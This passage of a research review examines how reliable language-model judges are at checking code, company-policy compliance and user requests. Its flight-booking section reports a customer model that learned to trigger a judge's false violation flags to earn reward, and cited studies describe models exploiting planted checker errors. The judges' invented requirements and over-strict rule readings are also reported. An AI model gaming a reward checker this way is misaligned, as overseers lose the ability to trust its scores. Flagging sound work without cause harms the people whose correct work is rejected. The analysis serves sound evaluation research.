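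GPT-4o changed the most. Between the shortest and the longest prompt, its false-alarm rate rose by 52 percentage points on MBPP and from 26.2% to 73.2% on HumanEval. It also practically stopped accepting buggy programs, but it had accepted few to begin with. On MBPP, its misses fell from 19 to about zero while its false alarms rose from 184 to 451, which is about 14 additional false alarms for each additional bug it caught.

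The other models did not all follow this pattern. Asking for an explanation alone raised the false-alarm rate in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in 6 and left it unchanged in one. Mistral-Small became more lenient on all three benchmarks. On HumanEval, its false-alarm rate fell from 35.9% to 31.1%, but its miss rate rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. The full prompt, however, produced more false alarms than the shortest one in all 15 combinations.

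For Claude and Gemini, however, the increase was only 4 to 10 points, and the rates can vary by that much between runs. When Jin and Chen used the full prompt again in a later experiment, Claude's false-alarm rate on HumanEval rose from 36.0% to 46.0%, and Gemini's fell from 34.1% to 25.0%.

### What the judges said was wrong

The two longer prompts yielded 4,190 false alarms with a stated reason. Jin and Chen assigned each one to a single category.

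| Claimed fault | What the judge asserted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2 |
| Added requirement | The code breaks a rule that the description does not contain | 14.1 |
| Boundary error | The code is off by one or mishandles a limit | 13.2 |
| Misread specification | The code breaks a rule that the judge has misunderstood | 11.7 |
| All others | Wrong input types, predicted crashes, speed, style, rounding and so on | 12.8 |

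Alleged logic and boundary errors made up 61% of these complaints. They were mostly fabricated evidence, since they described failures that do not occur. Nitpicks about speed and style were rare. Logic errors were the most common complaint for every judge. Llama-3.1-8B produced 217 of the 589 added requirements, a disproportionate share.

Many of the logic complaints did not include an input on which the program would fail. Jin and Chen therefore suggest requiring a judge to cite the clause that the code violates and give a concrete input and the wrong output it produces, though they did not test this.

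A judge's explanation can be wrong even when its verdict is right, as one of the buggy MBPP programs shows. The program should count the digits in a number. The usual method is to remove the last digit repeatedly, counting the steps, until the number reaches 0, but this program's loop runs until the number reaches 12. Given 12345, it would remove three digits, reach 12 and return 3 instead of 5. The judge rejected the program and explained this case correctly. It then said that the loop also stops too early for 11223305 and 4123459. But if the loop removes digits in the usual way, neither number ever becomes 12 (11223305 eventually becomes 112, then 11, 1 and 0), so the program would run forever. The judge also said that the program was missing logic, but the only fault was a 12 in place of a 0.

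This kind of misdiagnosis was common. When the judges rightly rejected a buggy program under the full prompt, they named the right symptom, such as a wrong output, more than 90% of the time, but the right type of bug only 38 to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B, the range was 42 to 52%. GPT-4o decided whether the explanations matched, so these figures depend on another model's judgment.

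In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models, from DeepSeek Coder 1.3B to GPT-4-turbo, judge Java and Python functions, then examined 15 wrongful rejections from each model by hand. In a third of these rejections, the judge had hallucinated, either criticising statements that were not in the function or claiming that the function failed to do something it did. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood code that was there. Less often, judges objected to library code they could not see, or to qualities unrelated to correctness, such as speed.

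### How many of the rejections were defensible

Jin and Chen count every rejection of a reference solution as an error, which is fair only if the description makes clear what the program should do. Suppose a task reads "remove the duplicates from a list" and the reference solution deletes every number that occurs more than once, turning [1, 2, 2, 3] into [1, 3]. A judge that interpreted this as keeping one copy of each number, giving [1, 2, 3], would reject the solution, and so would many programmers.

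Such disputes are likely with MBPP. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had crowd workers write its 974 tasks, each with a short description, a solution and three tests. The researchers then edited and checked 426 of the tasks to make them unambiguous to a human reader. Jin and Chen's counts imply that they used 510 to 535 MBPP tasks, so at least 80 were outside the checked set.

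Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *MHPP* that MBPP's descriptions average only 15.7 words. They traced 10.6% of strong models' errors on MBPP to unclear descriptions and another 8.2% to missing constraints or incorrect tests. The tests often settle what a vague description leaves open, so *CHORD* (2026), which describes a method for detecting hallucinations, includes them in the prompt as part of the task. Jin and Chen's judges were given only the description and the code.

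If unclear or defective tasks explain the same share of the judges' false alarms as of those programming errors, about a fifth of the false alarms on MBPP are defensible. The share could be somewhat higher. With the verdict-only prompt, every judge's false-alarm rate was higher on MBPP than on HumanEval, by 9 to 32 percentage points, and vague descriptions may be part of the reason. But the judges also rejected between 26% and 57% of the correct HumanEval programs.

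Vague descriptions also cannot easily explain why GPT-4o accepted 64% of the correct MBPP programs with one prompt and 12% with another, because the descriptions were the same. Crupi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. No reading of a description could make the original right and the rewritten version wrong. Most of the false alarms are therefore probably mistakes by the models, although a firm figure would require someone to check each rejection against its description.

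The choice of correct programs may exaggerate the problem. They were all reference solutions, whereas judges in practice often review code written by models. In the tests by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which were correct, but only 28% of all correct Java functions, human-written and model-written together. Part of this difference may be because models mostly succeed on the easier tasks.

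### Does asking for an explanation cause the false alarms?

A longer prompt could raise the false-alarm rate in two ways. It could make the judge worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones, or it could leave that ability alone and make the judge reject on weaker suspicion. A measure from signal detection theory, called d′ ("d prime"), helps to separate the two:

d′ = z(r) − z(f)

As before, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If the judge's suspicion scores follow normal curves of equal width for correct and buggy programs, changing the threshold for reporting a fault moves r and f in the same direction and leaves d′ unchanged. A judge that guesses has a d′ of 0. Jin and Chen's error rates give the following values of d′.

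| Judge | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, full prompt | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.02 | 2.01 | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 1.86 | 1.69 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.14 | 0.89 |

For Gemini and Claude, the full prompt seems only to have moved the threshold for rejecting a program. Claude's apparent gain on HumanEval comes from catching three more bugs. Mistral and Llama became slightly worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones, but chance could explain the changes. The measure can't be used for GPT-4o, because z(r) is infinite when a judge misses no bugs.

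The models wrote their verdicts before their explanations, so the instruction must have moved the threshold, not the explanation itself. In the full prompt, a "no" leads to two further tasks and a "yes" to none, so most of the text is about what to do with a faulty program. An output schema with no place for "no fault found" also pushes a model towards reporting a fault. This imbalance cannot be the only cause, because the shorter explanation prompt asked for reasons whichever way the verdict went, and GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on MBPP still doubled.

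Asking for analysis before the verdict seems to lower the false-alarm rate instead. In an earlier version of the experiment, Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tried a prompt that told the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and then compare the two. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval was 14.6% with this prompt, compared with 47.6% with the verdict-only prompt and 89.0% with the prompt that also requested an explanation and a fix. Across three models and three benchmarks, the comparison prompt lowered the rate in seven of nine cases. However, this version contained only correct programs, so the judges may simply have become more lenient. The rates are also unstable, since GPT-4o's verdict-only rate on HumanEval was 47.6% in this paper and 26.2% in the later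 one.

Crupi and colleagues found that asking for a rationale had almost no effect. On Java, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the test results (kappa) was 0.17 with a rationale and 0.16 without one; on Python, it was 0.07 and 0.05. Kappa can stay the same when the balance between misses and false alarms changes, but a shift as large as GPT-4o's would probably have affected it. Whether asking for reasons makes a judge stricter therefore seems to depend on the model and the wording. The evidence against asking for a fix in the same prompt is more consistent, though it comes from a single template.

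### Running the proposed fix

Programs can be run, so code review has a check that most other kinds of judging lack. When a judge rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, Jin and Chen's filter runs both programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the description.

| Original program | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
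| Passes | Fails | Accept the original, because the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Let the rejection stand |
| Fails | Fails | Fall back on the benchmark's tests and ask the judge again, up to twice; if this settles nothing, let the rejection stand |

Averaged over the five judges, the filter cut the false-alarm rate under the full prompt from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Llama-3.1-8B improved the most, from 90.8% to 23.6% on MBPP. No judge's miss rate rose by more than 2.5 points. The largest increases were on QuixBugs, where the tests are limited and a buggy program can pass them.

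These results make the method look better than it is, because the filter uses the same tests that come with the benchmark's answers. Anyone with a good set of tests can run them on the program directly and has little need for a judge. The reference solutions should pass the benchmark's tests, so the remaining false alarms presumably come from GPT-4o's extra tests or from rejections without a usable fix. If a reference solution fails an extra test, that test may check for something the description doesn't require, in which case the test writer has invented a requirement instead of the judge. Jin and Chen did not measure how well the filter works with generated tests alone, which a reviewer without tests would need to know.

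### Small models trained to judge code

Extra training is another possible remedy. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* reports an experiment with four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Before this extra training, the smallest, Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B, gave every program the same verdict, and adding two worked examples to the prompt helped none of the models much. The researchers then trained each model on 19,484 Java programs they had labelled as correct or incorrect by running tests.

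| Judge | Kappa before training | Kappa after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (no extra training) | 0.54 | – |

The best of the four slightly outperformed GPT-4.1-mini. The improvement came from catching more bugs. Llama-3.2 3B accepted 48% of the incorrect programs before training and 8% afterwards, while Gemma's figure fell from 78% to 15%. The researchers report that false alarms also increased. About 70% of the training programs were incorrect, which may have biased the models toward reporting bugs.

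Ignoring uncertain verdicts reduces the false alarms. The trained judges answer with a single token, and the probability a model assigns to that token is used as its confidence. When the researchers kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, about 90% of Llama-3.2 3B's rejections were right, but a quarter of the programs were left without a verdict. But about 70% of the test programs were incorrect. If only 10% were incorrect and the error rates stayed the same, about 30% of the rejections would be right.

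## A small judge checking company rules: CompliBench

You can test a program by running it, but to check whether a customer-service agent followed its company's rules, someone has to read the dialogue alongside the rule book. For CompliBench, published in April 2026, Yang and colleagues avoided most of that work by planting the violations themselves. The small judges missed most of these violations, but extra training on 1,400 examples brought one close to the best large models.

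### Planting the violations

The rules come from real companies in three industries: airlines, health care and insurance. Yang and colleagues removed identifying details and had a language model expand the rules into a larger pool. For each dialogue, they used the pool to put together a rule book with one step-by-step procedure, the general rules and some conditional ones. They secretly altered 30% of the steps in the procedure and, half of the time, also altered one conditional rule.

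One model played the company's agent and followed the altered rule book. Another played the customer and steered the conversation towards the altered rules. A third chose the rule that governed each of the agent's replies. If that rule had been altered, the reply counted as a violation of the original. The judge reads the finished dialogue with the original rule book, and the researchers already know which turn breaks which rule.

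The method works only if an altered rule contradicts the original. If the original tells the agent to offer at most three options, an altered rule to offer only two would be useless, because an agent that obeyed it would still comply with the original.

To get violations that are hard to spot, Yang and colleagues also kept an altered rule only if it changed the agent's reply and a model acting as judge reported no violation. This makes the test harder than everyday checking, but it may also let through some wrong labels, because the judge may have been right that there was no violation. A human expert who reviewed 100 of this judge's verdicts on airline dialogues disagreed with 16. A separate model checked that each reply in the final dialogues followed its assigned rule, and the expert agreed with 95 out of 100 of its verdicts.

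The benchmark has 318 dialogues: 85 from airlines, 111 from health care and 122 from insurance. They average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

### What the three scores measure

Strict guideline accuracy is the share of compliant turns for which the judge reports no violation and names the rule that governs the turn. Violation detection accuracy, which is the judge's recall, is the share of rule-breaking turns that the judge flags, even if it names the wrong rule. Conversation-level accuracy is the share of dialogues in which the judge gets both the rule and the verdict right on every turn.

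Subtracting the score on compliant turns from 100% gives only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because the errors also include turns where the judge found no fault but picked the wrong rule. In one insurance dialogue, the agent transferred a caller to a human and then said a polite goodbye. GPT-5 correctly found nothing wrong with the goodbye, but it matched the turn to the rule about transfers instead of the rule about ending calls, so the turn counted as an error.

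In the table, each cell gives the results for health care, insurance and airlines, in that order.

| Judge | Compliant turns: right rule and verdict (%) | Violations caught (%) | Dialogues entirely right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 / 57 / 52 | 15 / 27 / 20 | 0.2 / 2.2 / 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 51 / 43 | 22 / 37 / 25 | 1.8 / 1.1 / 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49 / 49 / 44 | 26 / 32 / 28 | 1.8 / 1.7 / 1.2 |
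| Qwen3-14B | 40 / 42 / 37 | 31 / 44 / 32 | 5.5 / 3.3 / 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93 / 92 / 92 | 78 / 84 / 81 | 28.4 / 30.0 / 47.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92 / 92 / 88 | 95 / 95 / 91 | 57.1 / 51.3 / 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87 / 89 / 89 | 89 / 87 / 89 | 45.7 / 39.4 / 51.5 |

The three small Qwen models and the small-tier GPT-4o-mini missed more than half of the violations in every industry. Their false-alarm rates are unknown. For Qwen3-8B in health care, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 51%, and anything above 26% would be worse than guessing. GPT-5's false-alarm rate was at most about 8% in every industry.

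Size alone does not explain the gap. Qwen3-14B caught more violations than Qwen3-4B but scored lower on compliant turns. Qwen3-30B-A3B caught 70 to 78% of the violations and Qwen3-32B caught only 41 to 58%, although the two have almost the same number of parameters.

True false-alarm rates are available for another group of judges, reward models, which are usually used to score answers during another model's training. They cannot name a rule, so Yang and colleagues scored them only on whether they flagged each turn. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three industries for six of the small reward models.

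| Reward model | False-alarm rate (%) | Violations caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 75–86 | 90–96 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 38–55 | 80–90 |
| CompassJudger-1-7B | 9–14 | 44–54 |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | 7–13 | 40–48 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 11–13 | 33–34 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3–5 | 35–47 |

Much of the difference between these models is in how readily they flag a turn. Eurus flags turns much more readily than URM, but the two are about equally good at telling violations from compliant turns. Recall minus the false-alarm rate averages 0.37 for Eurus and 0.39 for URM. If one turn in twenty broke a rule, though, about 45% of URM's reports on insurance dialogues would be correct, compared with 8% of Eurus's.

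### Training a small judge

The last row of the main table shows the same Qwen3-8B after extra training on 1,400 examples, all from the airline industry. GPT-5 was given the correct rules and verdicts for each example and only had to write the reasoning that explained them. Qwen3-8B then learned to reproduce this reasoning. Because the verdicts came from the planted violations and not from GPT-5, the small model could learn to catch violations that GPT-5 misses.

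The share of violations that Qwen3-8B caught rose from about 30% to almost 90%. It beat GPT-5 at catching violations and at judging whole dialogues correctly in all three industries, but trailed it by 3 to 6 points on compliant turns. Gemini 3 Pro's share of dialogues judged entirely correctly was 11 to 12 points higher than Qwen3-8B's in health care and insurance, but slightly lower in airlines. Qwen3-8B's false-alarm rate was at most 13%.

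The comparison before and after training is strong evidence that 8 billion parameters are enough for this task, and that the untrained model failed for a reason other than its size. It is weaker evidence that a small judge can replace a large one in a real call centre. The health-care and insurance rules were new to the trained model, but the test conversations came from the same pipeline as its training data, which altered the rules and simulated both speakers. Violations planted this way may share features that a model can learn from 1,400 examples but that real conversations lack. The filter also put the untrained models at a disadvantage, because it selected violations that an ordinary prompted judge had missed.

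A fairer test uses data from another team. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained small judges on existing safety data and synthetic dialogues governed by about 40,000 different policies. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 dialogues built from handwritten descriptions, and none of its rules appear in the training set. The trained 8B model reached an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 60.7% for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Training helped, but far less than in CompliBench.

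In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained judges of the same size to check the actions of AI agents that use software tools. They tested DynaGuard, the much larger GPT-5.2 and their own model on DynaBench and on their own test set, AdaptiveSafety. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Judge | AdaptiveSafety: false alarms (%) | AdaptiveSafety: violations caught (%) | DynaBench: false alarms (%) | DynaBench: violations caught (%) |
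|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 3 | 82 | 21 | 75 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 45 | 73 | 9 | 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 94 | 9 | 75 |

Each small judge had a low false-alarm rate on its own makers' data and a much higher one on the other team's. GPT-5.2, which neither team had trained, also raised far more false alarms on AdaptiveSafety than on DynaBench, so the data must account for part of DynaGuard's higher rate on AdaptiveSafety. That set includes cases in which a small change to a permission or an action turns a violation into compliance, and a judge that overlooks the change will raise a false alarm. But AdaGuard's rate rose from 3% on AdaptiveSafety to 21% on DynaBench, even though GPT-5.2 raised fewer false alarms on DynaBench. This suggests that AdaGuard had learned its makers' idea of a violation along with the general skill of checking rules.

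A trained judge can also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025), judges learned to pick which of two answers to a mathematical or general-knowledge question was correct. On the mathematical questions, every judge trained on answers from older, weaker models became less accurate when judging answers from newer, stronger ones. All of them also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. A company that replaces the model behind its chatbot may therefore also have to retrain the judge.

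### Too strict and too lenient at once

Yang and colleagues went through GPT-5's errors by hand and counted the causes.

| What went wrong | Errors on compliant turns | Errors on violating turns |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the turn to the wrong rule or step | 119 | 180 |
| Read a rule too strictly | 25 | 0 |
| Reasoned wrongly from one step to the next | 25 | 1 |
| Ignored evidence in the dialogue or the rules | 19 | 33 |
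| Accepted behaviour that did not satisfy the rule | 0 | 41 |
| Other | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 208 | 256 |

On compliant turns, GPT-5 was often too strict. It insisted on exact wording where the rule allowed a paraphrase, and it added dependencies between steps that were not in the rules, such as that the customer must explicitly agree to one step before the agent may begin the next. On violating turns, it was too lenient and accepted actions that only resembled what the rule required. Its false-alarm rate was only 3 to 4% if all 119 mismatches on compliant turns were like the polite goodbye, where it picked the wrong rule but reached the right verdict.

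In one of the over-strict readings, a caller asked an insurance company for copies of documents. The agent asked for two document titles and the period they should cover. The caller requested the declarations page for "this year's policy term" and the billing statement from June 2026. At the next step, the rule required the agent to read back both items and "the exact timeframe", then ask for confirmation. The agent repeated both requests in the caller's words and asked whether they were correct. GPT-5 reported a violation because "this year's policy term" is not an exact timeframe. But the rule only required the agent to repeat the request accurately, which it did, and the caller had never given calendar dates for the policy term.

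In another insurance dialogue, a caller wanted to cancel a policy "effective today", and the rule was to record a specific date. The agent recorded June 15, 2024, the date of the conversation, but GPT-5 flagged this as arbitrary. If the dialogue didn't indicate the current date, GPT-5 had no way to check it.

Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable. One airline rule requires an agent to transfer a caller with a damaged wheelchair "to a human agent or claims workflow". The agent instead began taking the claim details, and GPT-5 accepted this as a claims workflow. The benchmark counts it as a violation because no transfer took place, but a reasonable supervisor might agree with GPT-5. In a health-care dialogue, an altered step had led the agent to announce that all links would arrive through the current call channel. When the agent later promised a link through "this call channel", GPT-5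 flagged this because the rule required the channel the customer had selected. The benchmark treats the flag as a false alarm because the earlier turn had settled the channel. But GPT-5 had only the original rules, and the promise did depart from them.

Telling GPT-5 to be stricter or more lenient would only trade one kind of error for the other. The most common cause of both is choosing the wrong rule. When an agent breaks a rule, its reply can look like a proper response at another step of the procedure, and GPT-5 then matches it to that step and marks it as compliant. Presenting the rules separately could help the judge find the right one and so reduce both kinds of error. Hoover and colleagues labelled their training data this way because they consider general-purpose models best at judging one rule at a time.

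### User requests checked against policies

Judging the rules one at a time can also multiply false alarms. The evidence comes from *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026), which tested whether models could screen requests before they reach an organisation's AI system. The benchmark has nine policies, all prohibitions, and 225 requests. About 53% of the requests comply with every policy, and each of the others breaks exactly one.

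Many of the compliant requests are written to resemble violations. For example, one policy forbids users from asking for session cookies or temporary session files. A compliant request asks the system to store the user's working files temporarily and delete them after two days. The request shares the word "temporary" with the policy but has nothing to do with session files.

Cisneros-Velarde reports false positives of 37.78% for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.44% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B when all nine policies are in one prompt. These figures are shares of all requests, including those that broke a policy. Dividing them by the share of requests that were compliant, 53.33% in the results, gives false-alarm rates of 71% for Llama and 46% for gpt-oss. The table converts the other results in the same way.

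| Judge | False positives, share of all requests (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Violating requests flagged (%) | Violating requests matched to the right policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 24.4 | 46 | 92 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8 | 71 | 96 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 83 | 98 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 38 | 88 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 98 | 100 | 29 |

These judges flagged nearly every violation and many or most of the compliant requests, whereas the small judges in CompliBench missed most violations. Test design probably explains much of the difference. CompliBench selected violations that look compliant, while Cisneros-Velarde selected compliant requests that look like violations. Neither result applies directly to ordinary traffic, but judges can also have high flag rates on cases that were not selected this way. One judge in a flight-booking audit flagged 77%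 of cases.

When Cisneros-Velarde asked about each policy in a separate prompt, gpt-oss's false-alarm rate rose from 46% to 59% and Mistral's from 38% to 77%. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B flagged every request. Only Llama 3.3 70B improved, from 71% to 62%. A compliant request now had to pass nine checks. If each check raised a false alarm 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. A company with 50 rules would need a far lower error rate on each.

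Rewording the question brought the false alarms down again. Cisneros-Velarde had the model turn each request into a step-by-step plan, then asked whether the plan was associated with the forbidden action. Llama 3.1 8B's false-alarm rate fell from 100% to 19%, but it now missed 70% of the violating requests. Llama 3.3 70B did better with the new wording, with a false-alarm rate of 31% and a miss rate of 30%.

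Cisneros-Velarde draws a more favourable conclusion about small models, because the smallest Llama and Gemma models achieved higher accuracy than their larger relatives. Accuracy here is the share of all requests that the judge either correctly passed or matched to the right policy. The highest score was gpt-oss's 55.1%, and Gemma 3 1B came second with 53.3%, using a method that asks for arguments on both sides before the verdict. But a judge that approved every request would also score 53.3%. Gemma 3 1B nearly did this, passing 94% of the requests that broke a policy. Mistral 7B is better evidence for small models. With all the policies in one prompt, it separated violating from compliant requests about as well as gpt-oss did, although it named the right policy less often.

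## A judge that flagged 77% of cases: the flight-booking audit

Cisneros-Velarde's judges raised many false alarms on requests written to look like violations. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a 73% false-alarm rate in a judge that checked simulated conversations with a flight-booking assistant. They had also used this judge's verdicts to train another model, which learned to produce more of the false alarms.

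### The assistant and its judge

The assistant was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. It could search a synthetic database of flights and hold, book, change or cancel them. It had to follow 20 policies, such as quoting prices only in US dollars. A smaller model played the customer and was rewarded when the assistant violated a policy.

During training, programs checked 16 of the policies against the assistant's replies and the log of its actions. The other four seemed to require a judgment about meaning, so a language model helped score them. Mishra and colleagues name the models that played the assistant and the customer but not the one that acted as judge. Its size is unknown, so the results may not apply to small models.

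The judge received the text of one policy, the relevant part of the conversation and the evidence from the assistant's tools. It had to answer "violation" or "no violation" and give a one-sentence reason. The prompt did not suggest that there was a violation, and it limited the question to whether the assistant had complied.

### The check against human labels

Two of the paper's authors independently labelled 208 cases from 85 conversations and disagreed on only one. The table compares the judge's verdicts with the 207 labels they agreed on.

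| | Judge: violation | Judge: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| People: violation (42) | true report: 38 | miss: 4 |
| People: no violation (165) | false alarm: 121 | correct pass: 44 |

The judge flagged 159 cases (77%), while the people found violations in 42 (20%). It caught 38 of those 42, a recall of 90%, but it also flagged 121 of the 165 cases in which the people found no violation, a false-alarm rate of 73%. Of its 159 flags, 38 matched a violation the people found, a precision of 24%. Flagging cases at random would have given 20%.

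Precision varied widely between the four policies. The weights in the table are the points that each violation was worth in training.

| Policy | Weight | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Get the customer's explicit confirmation before holding, booking, changing or cancelling anything | 4 | 0 |
| Never reveal internal price tiers or fare codes | 2 | 18 |
| Suggest a round trip when a return is plausible | 0.5 | 12 |
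| Mention premium options when they are available | 0.5 | 65 |

The judge was wrong every time it reported a missing confirmation. The assistant rarely took an action that required confirmation. Of the 1,244 tool calls that Mishra and colleagues list from their final evaluations, 18 held or booked a flight and none cancelled one. They do not report the judge's reasons. The judge may have fabricated evidence by mistaking talk about a booking for an actual booking, or read the requirement too strictly and demanded confirmation for harmless steps such as a search.

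The human labels have limits too. The two annotators knew what the policies were meant to achieve, but the judge had only a sentence or so on each. Mishra and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 208 cases. If many came from conversations with customer models trained on the judge's flags, the sample would contain more false alarms than ordinary conversations do.

### Why the judge had seemed reliable

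Before the human study, Mishra and colleagues had checked only whether the judge agreed with itself. On 50 conversations, repeated calls gave the same label more than 90% of the time. But the judge agreed with the human labels in only 39.6% of cases. Given how often each side reported a violation, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement:

0.77 × 0.20 + 0.23 × 0.80 ≈ 0.34

Kappa was therefore only 0.084, and its 95% confidence interval, from −0.02 to 0.19, includes zero.

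As with the two markers that Tiwari tested, the judge's consistency did not show that it was accurate. A judge that flagged 77% of cases at random would repeat its own label about 64% of the time, so this one must have been applying a stable but wrong criterion. Of its 125 errors, 121 were false alarms. Another model can learn to trigger a stable error like this.

### Rewarding a model for the judge's flags

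At each training step, the customer model wrote four possible next messages. The conversation continued for a few turns from each one, and the judge and the programs scored the results. Training then made the higher-scoring messages more likely. Because of the scoring weights, a false alarm about a missing confirmation counted eight times as much as a correct report that the assistant had failed to mention a premium option.

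One training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), reinforces a message according to how far its score exceeds its group's average. With this method, the judge's flags for missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302 between saved versions of the customer model. Mishra and colleagues then searched the logs for booking actions without prior confirmation, and this exact check confirmed none of the flags. The customer model had become better at eliciting replies that the judge misread.

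Flags did not rise this way under a second method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses only the best and worst messages in each group. But the comparison includes only one trained model per method, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Replacing the judge with programmed checks

The paper's main measure is coverage, the share of the 20 policies for which at least one violation was found in 50 test conversations. With the judge, the best customer models reached 12 policies, or 60%. When Mishra and colleagues rescored the same models using programmed checks instead of the judge, the best models' coverage fell to 11 policies, or 55%, because the confirmation rule no longer counted toward it. An untrained customer model with 30 billion parameters stayed at 35%, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

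Coverage fell so little partly because 16 of the policies never depended on the judge. Coverage also counts a policy only once, whether there is one violation or 300, so the other three judged policies stayed in the total as long as the programs found at least one violation of each.

The violation count was much less robust. With the judge, the GRPO-trained customer model had 1,176 reported violations per 100 conversations. In a separate test scored only by programs, a GRPO model had 144. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different stages of training, but it suggests that most of the original reports depended on the judge.

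The programs can also be wrong. For three of the four policies, they search the text for patterns and compare the replies with the tools' output, so they may miss violations that depend on meaning. Mishra and colleagues do not report how often these checks agree with the human labels.

### Which errors a model can exploit

A faulty judge does not always ruin training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when a judge's errors are random. In their simplest case, a model gives either good or bad answers, and the share of bad ones, p, changes at the rate

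dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the speed of learning, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is Youden's J, recall minus the false-alarm rate. All the other factors are positive while the model gives both good and bad answers, so the sign of J determines whether the model gets better or worse. If J is positive, bad answers become rarer, and a low value only slows the improvement. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal at J = 0 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to its rewards.

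For the flight-booking judge, J was 0.90 − 0.73 = 0.17, so the formula predicts slow learning in the right direction. But this figure combines four policies, and the judge's errors were not random. The logs contained no real violation of the confirmation rule, so every reward for breaking it was a mistake.

This distinction is the main finding of *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. It concludes that an error's frequency matters less than whether the model in training can learn to trigger it. In one study it cites, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. By contrast, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted an error in an arithmetic checker that rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with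 a sound checker. The model did not exploit a planted error that worked only half the time.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on the scores of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge kept getting higher scores from that judge, while their scores from a much larger judge eventually fell. The decline was less severe when the small judge reasoned before scoring.

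Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the rewards seen during training are not enough, in general, to detect wrongly rewarded answers, so correctness must be audited separately. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's errors on outputs from the model being trained, at both the start and the end of training.

Mishra and colleagues suggest correcting the reward with the judge's measured error rates, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) does. That method estimates a single pair of error rates from a small labelled set. A single pair would fit the flight-booking judge badly because its precision ranged from 0% to 65% across the policies. Gupta and Joshi found no test of such corrections against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

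### False alarms that punish sound answers

In the flight-booking study, a false alarm earned the trained model a reward. More often, the judge grades the trained model's own answers, so a false alarm penalizes a sound answer. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this second setup with small models as both judges and students. The students answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" half a point.

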